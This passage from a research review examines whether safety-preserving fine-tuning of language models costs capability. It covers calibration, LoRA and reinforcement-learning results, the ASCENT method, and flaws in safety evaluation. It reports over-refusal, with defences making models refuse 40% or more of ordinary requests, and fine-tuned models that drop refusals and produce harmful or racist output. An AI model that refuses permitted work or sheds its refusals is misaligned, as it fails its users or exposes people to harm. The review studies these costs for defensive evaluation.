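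The Qwen models became better calibrated on sentiment tasks. Tropeano and colleagues think this happened because pruning lowered both the models' confidence and their accuracy, which narrowed the gap between the two. ECE can therefore fall even as a model gets worse, so neither ECE nor accuracy is enough to judge a model on its own.

Antidote and IRR work on individual weights, whereas Tropeano and colleagues removed whole layers to reduce computation, and they caution that other kinds of pruning may behave differently. Their results are a good reason to measure calibration after repairing a model by pruning, but they don't reliably indicate how large any loss would be.

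### Does LoRA protect calibration?

The idea that smaller weight changes preserve calibration goes back at least to Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA-7B, which had no safety training, on two instruction datasets. Full fine-tuning made calibration worse, usually more so with each pass over the data. With LoRA, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't make calibration significantly worse, perhaps because they used LoRA for that stage too.

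Later results are mixed, and they show that small updates such as LoRA's don't guarantee good calibration. *HypeLoRA* (2026) reports that LoRA had lower ECE than full fine-tuning on two language-understanding tasks and higher ECE on two others, including SST2 film reviews. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an ECE of 0.018 with full fine-tuning and about 0.15 with LoRA.

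### Two rival predictions

Safe LoRA, IRR and similar repairs undo part of a fine-tuning update, which brings the model closer to the aligned one. Hu and colleagues moved their models in the opposite direction, from the aligned model toward the pretrained one, and calibration improved. Repairs do not necessarily make calibration worse, though, because fine-tuning on a customer's data does not generally return a model to its pretrained state. The effect depends on whether plain fine-tuning had made the model better or worse calibrated than the aligned model.

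Repairs might harm calibration. If the aligned model is overconfident and ordinary fine-tuning corrects this, undoing the update would bring the overconfidence back. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored calibration (average ECE 0.034) in Qwen3 models that had gone through reinforcement learning. But the training answers came from the model itself, and a customer's data might have a different effect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also uses further fine-tuning to reduce overconfidence, but that training was designed for the purpose.

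*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) suggests a mechanism for such a loss. It presents evidence that some of the same attention heads carry signals for both refusal and hallucination (the invention of false facts). By its account, harmless fine-tuning suppresses those heads, which improves performance on the task but also weakens refusals. Strengthening the heads again to restore refusals might also bring back confident falsehoods, but this is conjecture, since the experiments concern the effects of fine-tuning and not of repairs.

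These methods might instead preserve calibration, because fine-tuning itself makes models overconfident. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that this happens mainly when the training data repeats what the model already knows. The model already answers correctly, so further training mostly raises its confidence. Data containing new knowledge improved calibration.

Both predictions could therefore be right for different customers. Suppose the aligned model has an ECE of 0.30. If fine-tuning on unfamiliar insurance rules lowers it to 0.10, a repair that undoes half of the update might leave it near 0.20, twice the ECE of plain fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on familiar arithmetic raises it to 0.40, the same repair might bring it down to about 0.35. These figures assume that ECE changes in proportion to how much of the update is undone, which is not always true, as the Llama-3.1 results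 show.

Repairs that add a safety vector can also push a model past the aligned one. Hu and colleagues ran the closest test of this, extending the path from pretrained to aligned Gemma-3-12B by 10%. ECE on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.533 to 0.548, and accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.4%. At twice the original distance, ECE was 0.672 and accuracy was close to chance. A safety vector such as RESTA's might have a much smaller effect because it points in a different direction, from a harmful model to the aligned one.

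### The experiment that would decide

A researcher could start with an overconfident aligned model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and fine-tune it with plain LoRA on two datasets of equal size and similar format, one that it can mostly answer already and one that is largely new to it. The simplest repair to test would be the one in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), which mixes the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

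θ_repaired = θ_aligned + μ × (θ_fine-tuned − θ_aligned)

Lowering μ from 1 to 0 in steps would show how calibration changes between the plain model and the aligned one. As μ falls, ECE should rise above the plain model's if pulling weights back harms calibration, and fall if it protects calibration. If the two datasets give opposite results, which prediction holds would depend on the customer's data.

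This would show the effect of returning toward the aligned model, but not whether protecting safety has a further effect. To test that, the researcher could apply Safe LoRA and IRR to the same fine-tuned models and compare each result with a merged model whose update has the same overall length. If Safe LoRA had a higher ECE than its merged counterpart at similar accuracy, the extra calibration error would come from which parts of the update it removed, not just how much it removed.

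The differences might be small, so the runs would need repeating. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the quality of confidence scores can change considerably after one more pass over the training data, and between runs that differ only in random seed. Three seeds for each dataset would require six training runs. None of the repairs would need further training on the task, though IRR would need one harmful copy of the aligned model.

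Measured ECE also depends on the number of questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.04 on 500 questions spread evenly over ten bins, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With 5,000 questions, this falls to about 0.014. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a model to agree with users raised ECE by 0.006, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance 38% of the time.

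The researcher should report ECE before and after recalibration, which uses labelled examples to learn how confidence relates to accuracy. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), recalibration reduced an aligned model's ECE from 0.182 to 0.021. The model's AUROC before recalibration was only 0.60, so its confidence was a weak guide to which answers were wrong. If a repair raised ECE but left AUROC unchanged, a customer with a few hundred labelled examples could probably correct this by recalibrating. A fall in AUROC would be more serious, because rescaling confidence does not change which answers the model is more confident about.

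The *SafeTuneBed* toolkit (2025) is a convenient starting point because it already runs plain LoRA, Lisa, Vaccine and Safe LoRA on seven tasks under one procedure. Adding ECE would extend the comparison to methods that act before and during fine-tuning.

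## Is the trade-off between safety and capability unavoidable?

Much of the trade-off is avoidable, because some methods beat others on both safety and capability. But some of it is probably unavoidable, because if a customer needs answers to the same requests that the safety data teaches a model to refuse, no training method can satisfy both demands. Existing theory identifies this conflict but doesn't show how large it is in practice. The main experiments that report no trade-off each measured only one of the four possible costs.

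### Inefficiency and the frontier

Suppose three methods give these results on the same model:

| Method | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% |
| B | 5% | 65% |
| C | 2% | 55% |

Method A is inefficient because switching to B improves both safety and capability. Choosing between B and C means giving up some of one to gain more of the other. B and C lie on the Pareto frontier, which *SAHOO* (2026) defines as the set of points where improving either capability or alignment makes the other worse.

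An experiment can only find the frontier of the methods it includes. If someone invented a method with a harmful-response rate of 2% and an accuracy of 65%, B and C would become inefficient too. To show that a trade-off is unavoidable, one would have to prove that no method could do better than those on the frontier.

### Limiting the safety loss

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two strategies mathematically. In one, a developer fine-tunes on task data while keeping the loss on safety examples low. Since the original safety data is often secret, the developer uses a substitute and minimizes

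task loss + λ × loss on the substitute safety data

The safety gap is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest achievable loss. The capability gap is the same difference for the task data. Chen and colleagues prove that the safety gap is at most the sum of three kinds of terms: one that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, one that grows with the difference between the substitute and original prompts, and others that grow with the difference between their answers. For the capability gap, they prove

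capability gap ≤ λ × Σₓ D(x) × KL(safety answers to x, task answers to x)

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the two sets of answers differ.

For example, an assistant for locksmiths may need to explain how to open a lock without a key, while the safety data contains a refusal of the same question. If shared prompts make up 1% of the safety data, the KL divergence on them is 3 and λ is 0.5, the capability gap is at most 0.5 × 0.01 × 3, or 0.015. Raising λ protects safety better but allows a larger capability gap.

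If the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero. The gap cannot be negative, so it is also zero, however large λ is. In that case the theorem rules out a trade-off on the task data.

This result depends on strong assumptions. Log-probabilities must stay within fixed limits, and the model must be able to produce the desired answers. The proof also assumes that a single set of weights can give the task answers on every task prompt and the safety answers on every safety prompt that is not also a task prompt, and that training finds the best possible solution. Real training can fall short, partly because learning to answer one prompt changes the answers to others. A method can therefore lose capability even when the two goals are compatible.

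### Limiting movement of the weights

The other strategy uses no safety data. It keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model's. Chen and colleagues assume that the losses change smoothly near the aligned model and derive two bounds:

safety gap ≤ aligned model's safety gap + Lₛε

capability gap ≤ aligned model's capability gap − ‖g‖² / (2L_f)

Lₛ is the most that the safety loss can change per unit of change in the weights, g is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model, and L_f limits how quickly that gradient changes. A model can learn more safely if its safety loss is insensitive to small weight changes and its task loss falls steeply.

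The second bound cannot hold for every ε. If ε is zero, the weights cannot move, but the formula still gives a positive improvement. The proof uses a step of length ‖g‖/L_f, so ε must be at least that large. For a smaller ε, the same reasoning guarantees an improvement of ε‖g‖ − L_fε²/2. With ‖g‖ = 2 and L_f = 4, the full guarantee of 0.5 requires an ε of at least 0.5, while an ε of 0.1 guarantees only 0.18. A tighter limit therefore protects safety better but guarantees less learning.

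All these results are upper bounds, so they limit how large a loss can be but don't show that any loss must occur. Chen and colleagues describe them as fundamental limits, but proving that the trade-off is unavoidable would require a lower bound showing that every model with a small safety gap has at least some capability gap.

Their experiments agree with the theory's main predictions. They trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, which they treated as the safety data, and then fine-tuned the model on other datasets. Substitute data preserved performance on Orca better when GPT-4 had written its answers than when an older model had answered the same prompts. Training on code edits, which overlap little with Orca, left the smallest capability gap, though code edits may also be easier to predict because they repeat much of the original code.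 Limiting how far the weights could move kept the safety gap small but restricted task learning more than using substitute data did.

Chen and colleagues measured only losses, and their "safety" data consists of ordinary instructions. Their experiments therefore test how well a model keeps one set of answers while learning another, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### From loss to benchmark scores

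Benchmark scores can change a lot even when the loss gap is small. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the capability lost through safety training as a fall in evaluation scores, but controls a loss during training because scores often take a lot of compute or have no usable gradient. One wrong digit in a 300-token solution may barely affect the average loss but make the final answer wrong. A model may also assign low probability to the reference solution because it would solve the problem correctly in another way.

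Averages cause a similar problem for safety. Suppose a model almost always refuses each of 100 harmful requests, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing one of them to 1%. The loss on that request rises by about 4.6, but the average loss rises by only 0.046. The average would rise by the same amount if the probability of refusing each request fell to about 95.5%. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often safety gets worse on individual examples, because a limit on the average can hide severe damage to a small group of them.

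The two gaps also cover only the prompts in their own datasets. Over-refusal and losses of general capability can appear on any other prompt.

### Safety training after reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present the best-known experimental case for a trade-off. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Learning to reason had weakened these models' refusals, so the researchers added safety training and measured how much reasoning ability it removed.

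This reverses the usual order in safety-preserving fine-tuning, where the task training comes last. The findings apply most directly to repairing a fine-tuned model with further safety training, and they provide little evidence about methods that constrain the task training itself.

Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They compared DirectRefusal examples, which pair harmful requests with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, and SafeChain examples, which contain long chains of thought. The table shows results for s1.1-32B on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

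| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| With SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful responses but left the model eight points worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful-response rate and lowered the model's reasoning score by seven points. SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME is only three of 30 problems. Its loss of 21 problems on MATH500 is firmer evidence of a decline.

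They also tested two other 32-billion-parameter models on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both and cut harmful responses to 6.3% and 1.2%. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one point, but its harmful-response rate fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. In the other model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy from 49.49% to 41.41%, while the harmful-response rate rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO did better on both measures without SafeChain, so the lost accuracy brought no gain in safety.

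Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, they used only full fine-tuning, and a different training method gives much better results with the same data.

### Safety training with LoRA

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three smaller DeepSeek reasoning models on DirectRefusal. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but kept their reasoning scores close to the originals. Some scores fell slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score. A rank of 1 was enough, which means the update to each adapted matrix changed its output in only one direction.

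They argue that refusal needs only a few directions in the weights, while full fine-tuning changes many more and disturbs reasoning along the way. In a simplified mathematical model, they find

damage to the original ability ∝ (unneeded rank) / (dimension of the original ability)

LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability being preserved is complex. This fits their report that LoRA was no longer effective when they gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

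Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found the opposite for instruction-tuned models. They trained several on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, with and without 12,000 general examples mixed in. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
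|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| Full, safety and general data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |

Full fine-tuning on the mixed data did worse than LoRA on every measure, so it was an inefficient way to trade safety against capability. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone produced a less capable model than LoRA did, but left almost no harmful responses. LoRA and safety-only full fine-tuning are both on the frontier, meaning that no other method tested was both safer and more capable than either of them.

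LoRA was less successful with Mistral-7B, whose MMLU score fell from 56.8% to 53.4% and MT-Bench score from 6.55 to 6.20. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 3.8 points. The conflict with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result remains unexplained. The two groups also disagree about rank. Mou and colleagues found that very low ranks can do more damage and that the larger Qwen model needed a rank of 16.

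Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to its safety update being nearly orthogonal to the original weights. The columns of V₀ are the main input directions of the original weights, and the columns of V_Δ are those of the safety update. When V_ΔᵀV₀ is zero, the two sets are orthogonal, and an input that lies in one set of directions has no effect through the other. The largest entry of V_ΔᵀV₀ was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

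This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. Mou and colleagues generally compared only the eight strongest directions on each side, while a layer 4,096 wide has 4,096 input directions. Two random directions in such a layer typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so low values are expected by chance. The comparison shows that LoRA avoids the model's most heavily used directions and that full fine-tuning does not. A LoRA update could still affect the thousands of other directions the model uses. Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for separate safety directions and found none.

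*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that a task update can start nearly orthogonal to safety-related directions and still drift into them as training continues. This matters if a customer fine-tunes a model after a developer has added a LoRA safety update.

The main unmeasured cost is over-refusal. Mou and colleagues read model replies and noticed that full fine-tuning on safety data made some models refuse harmless requests, but they report no over-refusal rate for LoRA. Their training data resembles the jailbreak-only data that Gupta and colleagues used to train a Llama model, which then refused about 80% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

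### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces supplied answers with the model's own attempts. A program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this can improve reasoning without weakening refusals. They treat each reply as following one of several paths r, with a success rate g(r) and a safety rate s(r). The best solution multiplies each path's original probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The change in safety is then

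covariance of s and w / average of w

If successful paths are no more or less safe than others, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

However, the theory leaves out the main danger. The training objective covers only the prompts in the training data, so when a model trains on school mathematics, the objective does not determine how the model will respond to harmful requests.

Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound on how much the safety rate can change when safety and success are related, but it can be too loose to be useful. With the β of 0.001 used for their 32-billion-parameter model, the best solution would keep almost only successful paths. If half of the starting model's attempts follow paths that always succeed and half follow paths that never do, the bound allows the safety rate to change by 1, the largest change possible.

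In their experiments, the harmful-response rate fell on average by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. The changes differed between starting models. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and the harmful-response rate on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, the largest of their five safety sets.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | Harmful-response rate |
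|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | Verifiable rewards | 64.6 → 78.2 | 26.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (mathematics model) | Verifiable rewards | 63.6 → 80.2 | 62.6 → 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards | 77.2 → 76.2 | 14.3 → 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards | 81.6 → 82.2 | 9.9 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 81.6 → 93.2 | 9.9 → 27.5 |
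| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 81.6 → 91.6 | 9.9 → 50.3 |

The large gains from verifiable rewards came in models without instruction tuning. The aligned models gained almost nothing on MATH500 and became somewhat more harmful on BeaverTails, though the 32-billion-parameter model changed little on the other four safety sets. On AIME 2024, that model improved from 13.3% to 16.7%, a gain of one problem, while the supervised models, which were trained on different data, reached 53.3% and 60.0%.

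These results therefore do not show that verifiable rewards preserve safety better than supervised training at the same level of ability. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same aligned model on the same problems, one with each method, save checkpoints throughout, and compare harmful-response rates at equal accuracy.

Another possible drawback is that the model becomes less likely to admit when it cannot answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning had this effect on unanswerable questions because the reward did not discourage confident guesses. Adding unanswerable mathematics problems to the training data reduced the effect. Cho and colleagues did not test for it.

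Researchers are also using verifiable rewards for safety training itself. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a reasoning model to think about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with several such rewards. The aim is to avoid the loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues found.

### ASCENT

*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in both safety and task performance. The method alternates between safety updates and task training. For each safety update, it runs harmful prompts through the model, has a safety judge score the replies, and estimates the gradient of the score with respect to each weight matrix. It then changes the matrix along the 32 strongest components of that gradient. Qi and colleagues call this step calibration, but it is unrelated to the model's confidence.

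ASCENT also filters the task updates. If a task update has an amount c of a safety-related component, the filter leaves c unchanged when it helps safety and replaces it when it harms safety:

c → c / (1 + λw²)

The weight w is larger for components that matter more to safety. ASCENT re-estimates the safety gradient every 16 training steps because the relevant directions change as the model learns.

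Qi and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on summarization, news classification, GSM8K and science questions. ASCENT had the best task score and the lowest harmful-response rate in all 16 combinations of model and task. Its largest gain over the aligned model was 20.3 points on summarization, from 26.5 to 46.8, but plain fine-tuning had already reached 46.3.

In the most informative comparison, the other methods use the same safety examples, number of safety updates and limit on the size of each update. The table shows average changes from plain fine-tuning for two models on all four tasks.

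| Method | Task score | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety gradient, ordinary task training | −12.7 | −15.5 |
| 32 components, ordinary task training | −6.6 | −13.6 |
| ASCENT | +0.9 | −24.4 |

ASCENT outperformed both alternatives on both measures, so access to safety data cannot fully explain its advantage. In this comparison, much of the apparent trade-off came from inefficient training.

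The filter's large effect is puzzling, though. Qi and colleagues set λ to 1, and the squares of the 32 weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, the filter shrinks each harmful component by only 3%, and it can never shrink one by more than half. Yet in another experiment, adding the filter raised task scores by 2.8 to 4.4 points and lowered the harmful-response rate by about another seven points. It is hard to see how slightly weakening parts of the task update could improve the task score so much. Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on ASCENT as proof that safety and capability can improve together.

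ASCENT may also cause over-refusal, because its safety score depends only on replies to harmful prompts, and the task data discourages refusals only on prompts similar to those it contains. Qi and colleagues tested safety on JailbreakBench but left out the 100 harmless prompts in the test split they used.

### Do better optimizers or better data remove the trade-off?

The three main cases against a fixed trade-off cover few of the possible costs:

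| Work | Task accuracy | General capability | Over-refusal | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues (LoRA) | No customer task | Conversation, knowledge, mathematics, code | No | No |
| Cho and colleagues (verifiable rewards) | Mathematics | No | No | No |
| ASCENT | Four tasks | No | No | No |

A method that improves safety and task accuracy may therefore have moved the cost elsewhere without removing it.

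On the measures used, these experiments are good evidence that a better optimizer can reduce the trade-off. LoRA preserved much more reasoning than full fine-tuning on the same refusals, and ASCENT beat other methods that used the same safety data. Tuning the settings of hardening methods also reduced their capability losses in most cases. But the improved methods still involve a trade-off. The table shows ASCENT's average results on GSM8K for four models as Qi and colleagues changed the number of training steps between safety updates.

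| Steps between updates | Accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 90.9 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 91.6 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 92.0 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 92.1 | 9.4 |
| 24 | 92.1 | 11.7 |

More frequent safety updates made the models safer but less accurate. Between 4 and 16 steps per update, each improvement in one score came with a loss in the other. Going from 20 steps to 24 increased harmful responses without improving accuracy. A better method might beat all six settings, but ASCENT has not eliminated the trade-off.

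Choosing better data has been less successful. Guo and colleagues selected the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, but their model was still unsafe. Mou and colleagues tried three sources of general data in full fine-tuning. OpenOrca preserved the most capability, while LIMA improved safety the most but also lost the most capability. Increasing the share of general data also preserved capability at the expense of safety. These choices mostly exchanged safety for capability or the reverse, whereas switching to LoRA improved the trade-off itself.

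Even perfect optimization would not remove the conflict in Chen and colleagues' capability bound. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question, the model has to treat them alike, so raising the chance of helping one raises the chance of helping the other. Better data can reduce this conflict by adding context that separates the two cases, such as a system instruction stating that the service has verified its users' trade. The model can then learn a different answer for each case. This works only if the burglar cannot supply the same context.

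## Which measurements would reveal the real costs?

An adequate test would compare the protected model with one fine-tuned without protection, choosing the training settings for both with equal care. It would repeat the training several times, try several strengths of protection, and cover abilities outside the fine-tuning task. It would also check the safety scores for errors, which can make a protective method look better or worse than it is.

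### Errors in safety scores

Training a model to give very short answers can make its safety score meaningless. This happened to some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on ARC and BoolQ. When asked for help destroying evidence of a murder, one Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE". The judge, Llama Guard, marked this reply as unsafe, although it gave no help with the request.

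This error makes protective methods look better than they are. It probably explains part of Safe LoRA's large safety gain for the smaller Qwen model on ARC, since that model's measured harmfulness generally rose as its replies became less coherent.

A loss of ability can also make a model look safer. *TamperBench* scores replies to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to replies that are compliant, specific and convincing. After attacks on their safeguards, two pretrained Qwen3 models refused about equally often, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.76 on average and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.84. *TamperBench* attributes the gap mainly to the smaller model's worse answers. A protective method that damaged a model's writing could lower the score in the same way.

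Compliance and harmfulness can also move in opposite directions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues judged the same replies twice, once for whether the model complied and once for whether the content was harmful. As they trained the smallest Llama model for longer, it often complied with more requests while its replies became less harmful. A researcher could report a loss of safety using the compliance measure or a gain using the harmfulness measure.

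Measured safety also depends on the choice of harmful requests. After GSM8K training, the larger Llama model was much safer than the aligned model on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, but less safe on 500 clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails. Researchers should therefore use at least two sets of requests and report the results separately.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. This catches many incoherent replies but not all. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model that repeats one word, as the CTRL model sometimes did, could get a good score. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, and the judge should have a separate category for replies that don't address the request.

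### Differences between training runs

Two training runs can give noticeably different safety scores even if they differ only in the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B five times on each of two instruction datasets. After four passes over one of them, Dolly, the five Llama models complied with 73% to 82% of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests. A researcher who compared one run without a protective method to one run with it could therefore report a nine-point improvement by chance, even if the method had no effect.

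Some of this variation comes from how the model generates text. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, while higher temperatures make its choices more random. At 0.7, one fine-tuned Llama model refused to insult Asian students in one reply and wrote racist remarks about them in another. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. However, the Llama ranges overlapped so much that a single run at each temperature could have suggested the opposite.

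Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs and tests at every generation setting available to users. They measured only harmful output, so their results don't show how much task accuracy or over-refusal varies between seeds.

### A well-tuned baseline

How much plain fine-tuning damages safety depends heavily on ordinary training settings. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca with two learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of examples per weight update). The harmful-response rate ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%, and it roughly doubled at every batch size when the learning rate rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also reports more harmful output at higher learning rates and suggests a lower learning rate as a simple protection.

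A protective method can therefore get credit for preventing damage that better training settings would have prevented. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested how much of this damage better settings alone could prevent. They trained three aligned models on Dolly and searched over learning rate, batch size, training length and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. Each cell in the table gives the result with ordinary settings, then with the best ones they found.

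| Model | Harmful responses, AdvBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 → 4.6 | 57.5 → 48.9 | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5 → 13.3 | 83.1 → 66.7 | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 → 18.3 | 80.0 → 65.7 | 82.9 → 77.6 |

Tuning removed most harmful responses to plain requests but far fewer harmful responses to jailbreaks. It also made all three models do five to nine points worse on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, many of which resemble attacks. A tuned baseline therefore needs the same broad testing as a protected model.

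Kim and colleagues also proposed a protective method that keeps a running average of the weights:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

A larger η gives more weight to the past and should keep the model closer to the aligned one. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, with MT-Bench as the measure of usefulness:

| Version | MT-Bench | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
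| Plain, ordinary settings | 4.46 | 15.96 |
| Plain, tuned | 4.89 | 4.62 |
| Averaging, η = 0.01 | 4.00 | 10.19 |
| Averaging, η = 0.25 | 4.33 | 2.70 |
| Averaging, η = 0.4 | 3.29 | 0.00 |

Compared with ordinary settings, averaging at η = 0.25 looks like a good tradeoff, lowering the MT-Bench score by 0.13 points and the rate of harmful responses by 13 percentage points. Compared with the tuned model, it lowers the score by 0.56 points and the harmful response rate by about two percentage points. On Alpaca, however, averaging beat the tuned model on both measures, so using a tuned baseline doesn't always make a method look worse.

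It is also unclear why averaging works so well. With η at 0.25, the average should trail the current weights by only about a third of a training step. If training continues from the average each time, this should be much like lowering the learning rate by a quarter. The plain baseline should therefore get an equally thorough search over learning rates before anyone credits the averaging.

The search must also account for task accuracy. While developing DataRx, Zhang and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally improved task accuracy, and they suspect that earlier studies that used low rates underestimated the danger to safety. A rate that suits the general instructions in Dolly may be too low for an unfamiliar task.

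### Setting up the comparison

The test needs an aligned model, a model fine-tuned plainly with ordinary settings, a model fine-tuned plainly with tuned settings, and a model fine-tuned with the protective method. Including the ordinary settings makes the results comparable with earlier papers. The difference between the last two models shows what the protective method adds to good training.

Both of those models should get the same tuning effort. A researcher who tries 12 combinations of settings for the protective method should also try 12 for plain fine-tuning. The researcher should then select a checkpoint for each method by the same rule, such as choosing the safest one whose accuracy is within one point of the best. That selection should use one set of questions and the reported results another, since the best of many scores tends to be partly lucky. In the retest of Safe LoRA, this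 would have meant reporting the safest plain checkpoint alongside the safest protected one.

Papers should report results at several strengths of protection. Suppose a model fine-tuned without protection scores 65% on its task, with a harmful-response rate of 8%. The protected model scores 66% with a rate of 7% at a weak setting, and 60% with a rate of 2% at a strong one. A paper that reported only the weak setting would show no loss of accuracy, while one that reported only the strong setting would show a five-point loss. A customer needs both results to decide how much accuracy to give up for the extra safety.

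For hardening methods, the researcher should test the model both before and after the customer's fine-tuning, because task training can hide the damage.

### What to measure

The table lists the measures, a suitable test for each, and a failure that it could reveal.

| Measure | Suitable test | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | New examples of the customer's task | The model has not learned the job |
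| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU-Pro | Lost abilities that the task does not require |
| Open-ended writing | Blind comparison of two models' replies | Vague, clumsy or unusually short answers |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Ignored limits on length or format |
| Coding | LiveBench-Coding | Programs that no longer work |
| Refusals of borderline requests | XSTest or OR-Bench | Refusals triggered by alarming words |
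| Refusals of ordinary requests | Open Assistant | Refusals with no obvious trigger |
| Calibration | ECE and AUROC | Misleading confidence |
| Coherence | Perplexity and a reading of sample replies | Replies that do not address the request |
| Harmful responses | Two sets of requests, judged for both refusal and harm | Safety gains that depend on one test or judge |

Even the broad evaluation in *Safety Direction Adapter* leaves out open-ended writing and refusals of ordinary requests.

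Ordinary requests need their own test because a method can handle borderline requests fairly well and still refuse many everyday ones. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences that work while a model is running. One, a perplexity filter, blocks prompts that look like improbable text to catch jailbreaks made of odd strings. Another, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request before answering it. The table shows how often three models fully refused harmless prompts from XSTest, then ordinary user requests from Open Assistant.

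| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Self-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 / 1.6 | 18.0 / 42.9 | 17.2 / 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4 / 2.8 | 16.8 / 44.5 | 53.2 / 14.6 |
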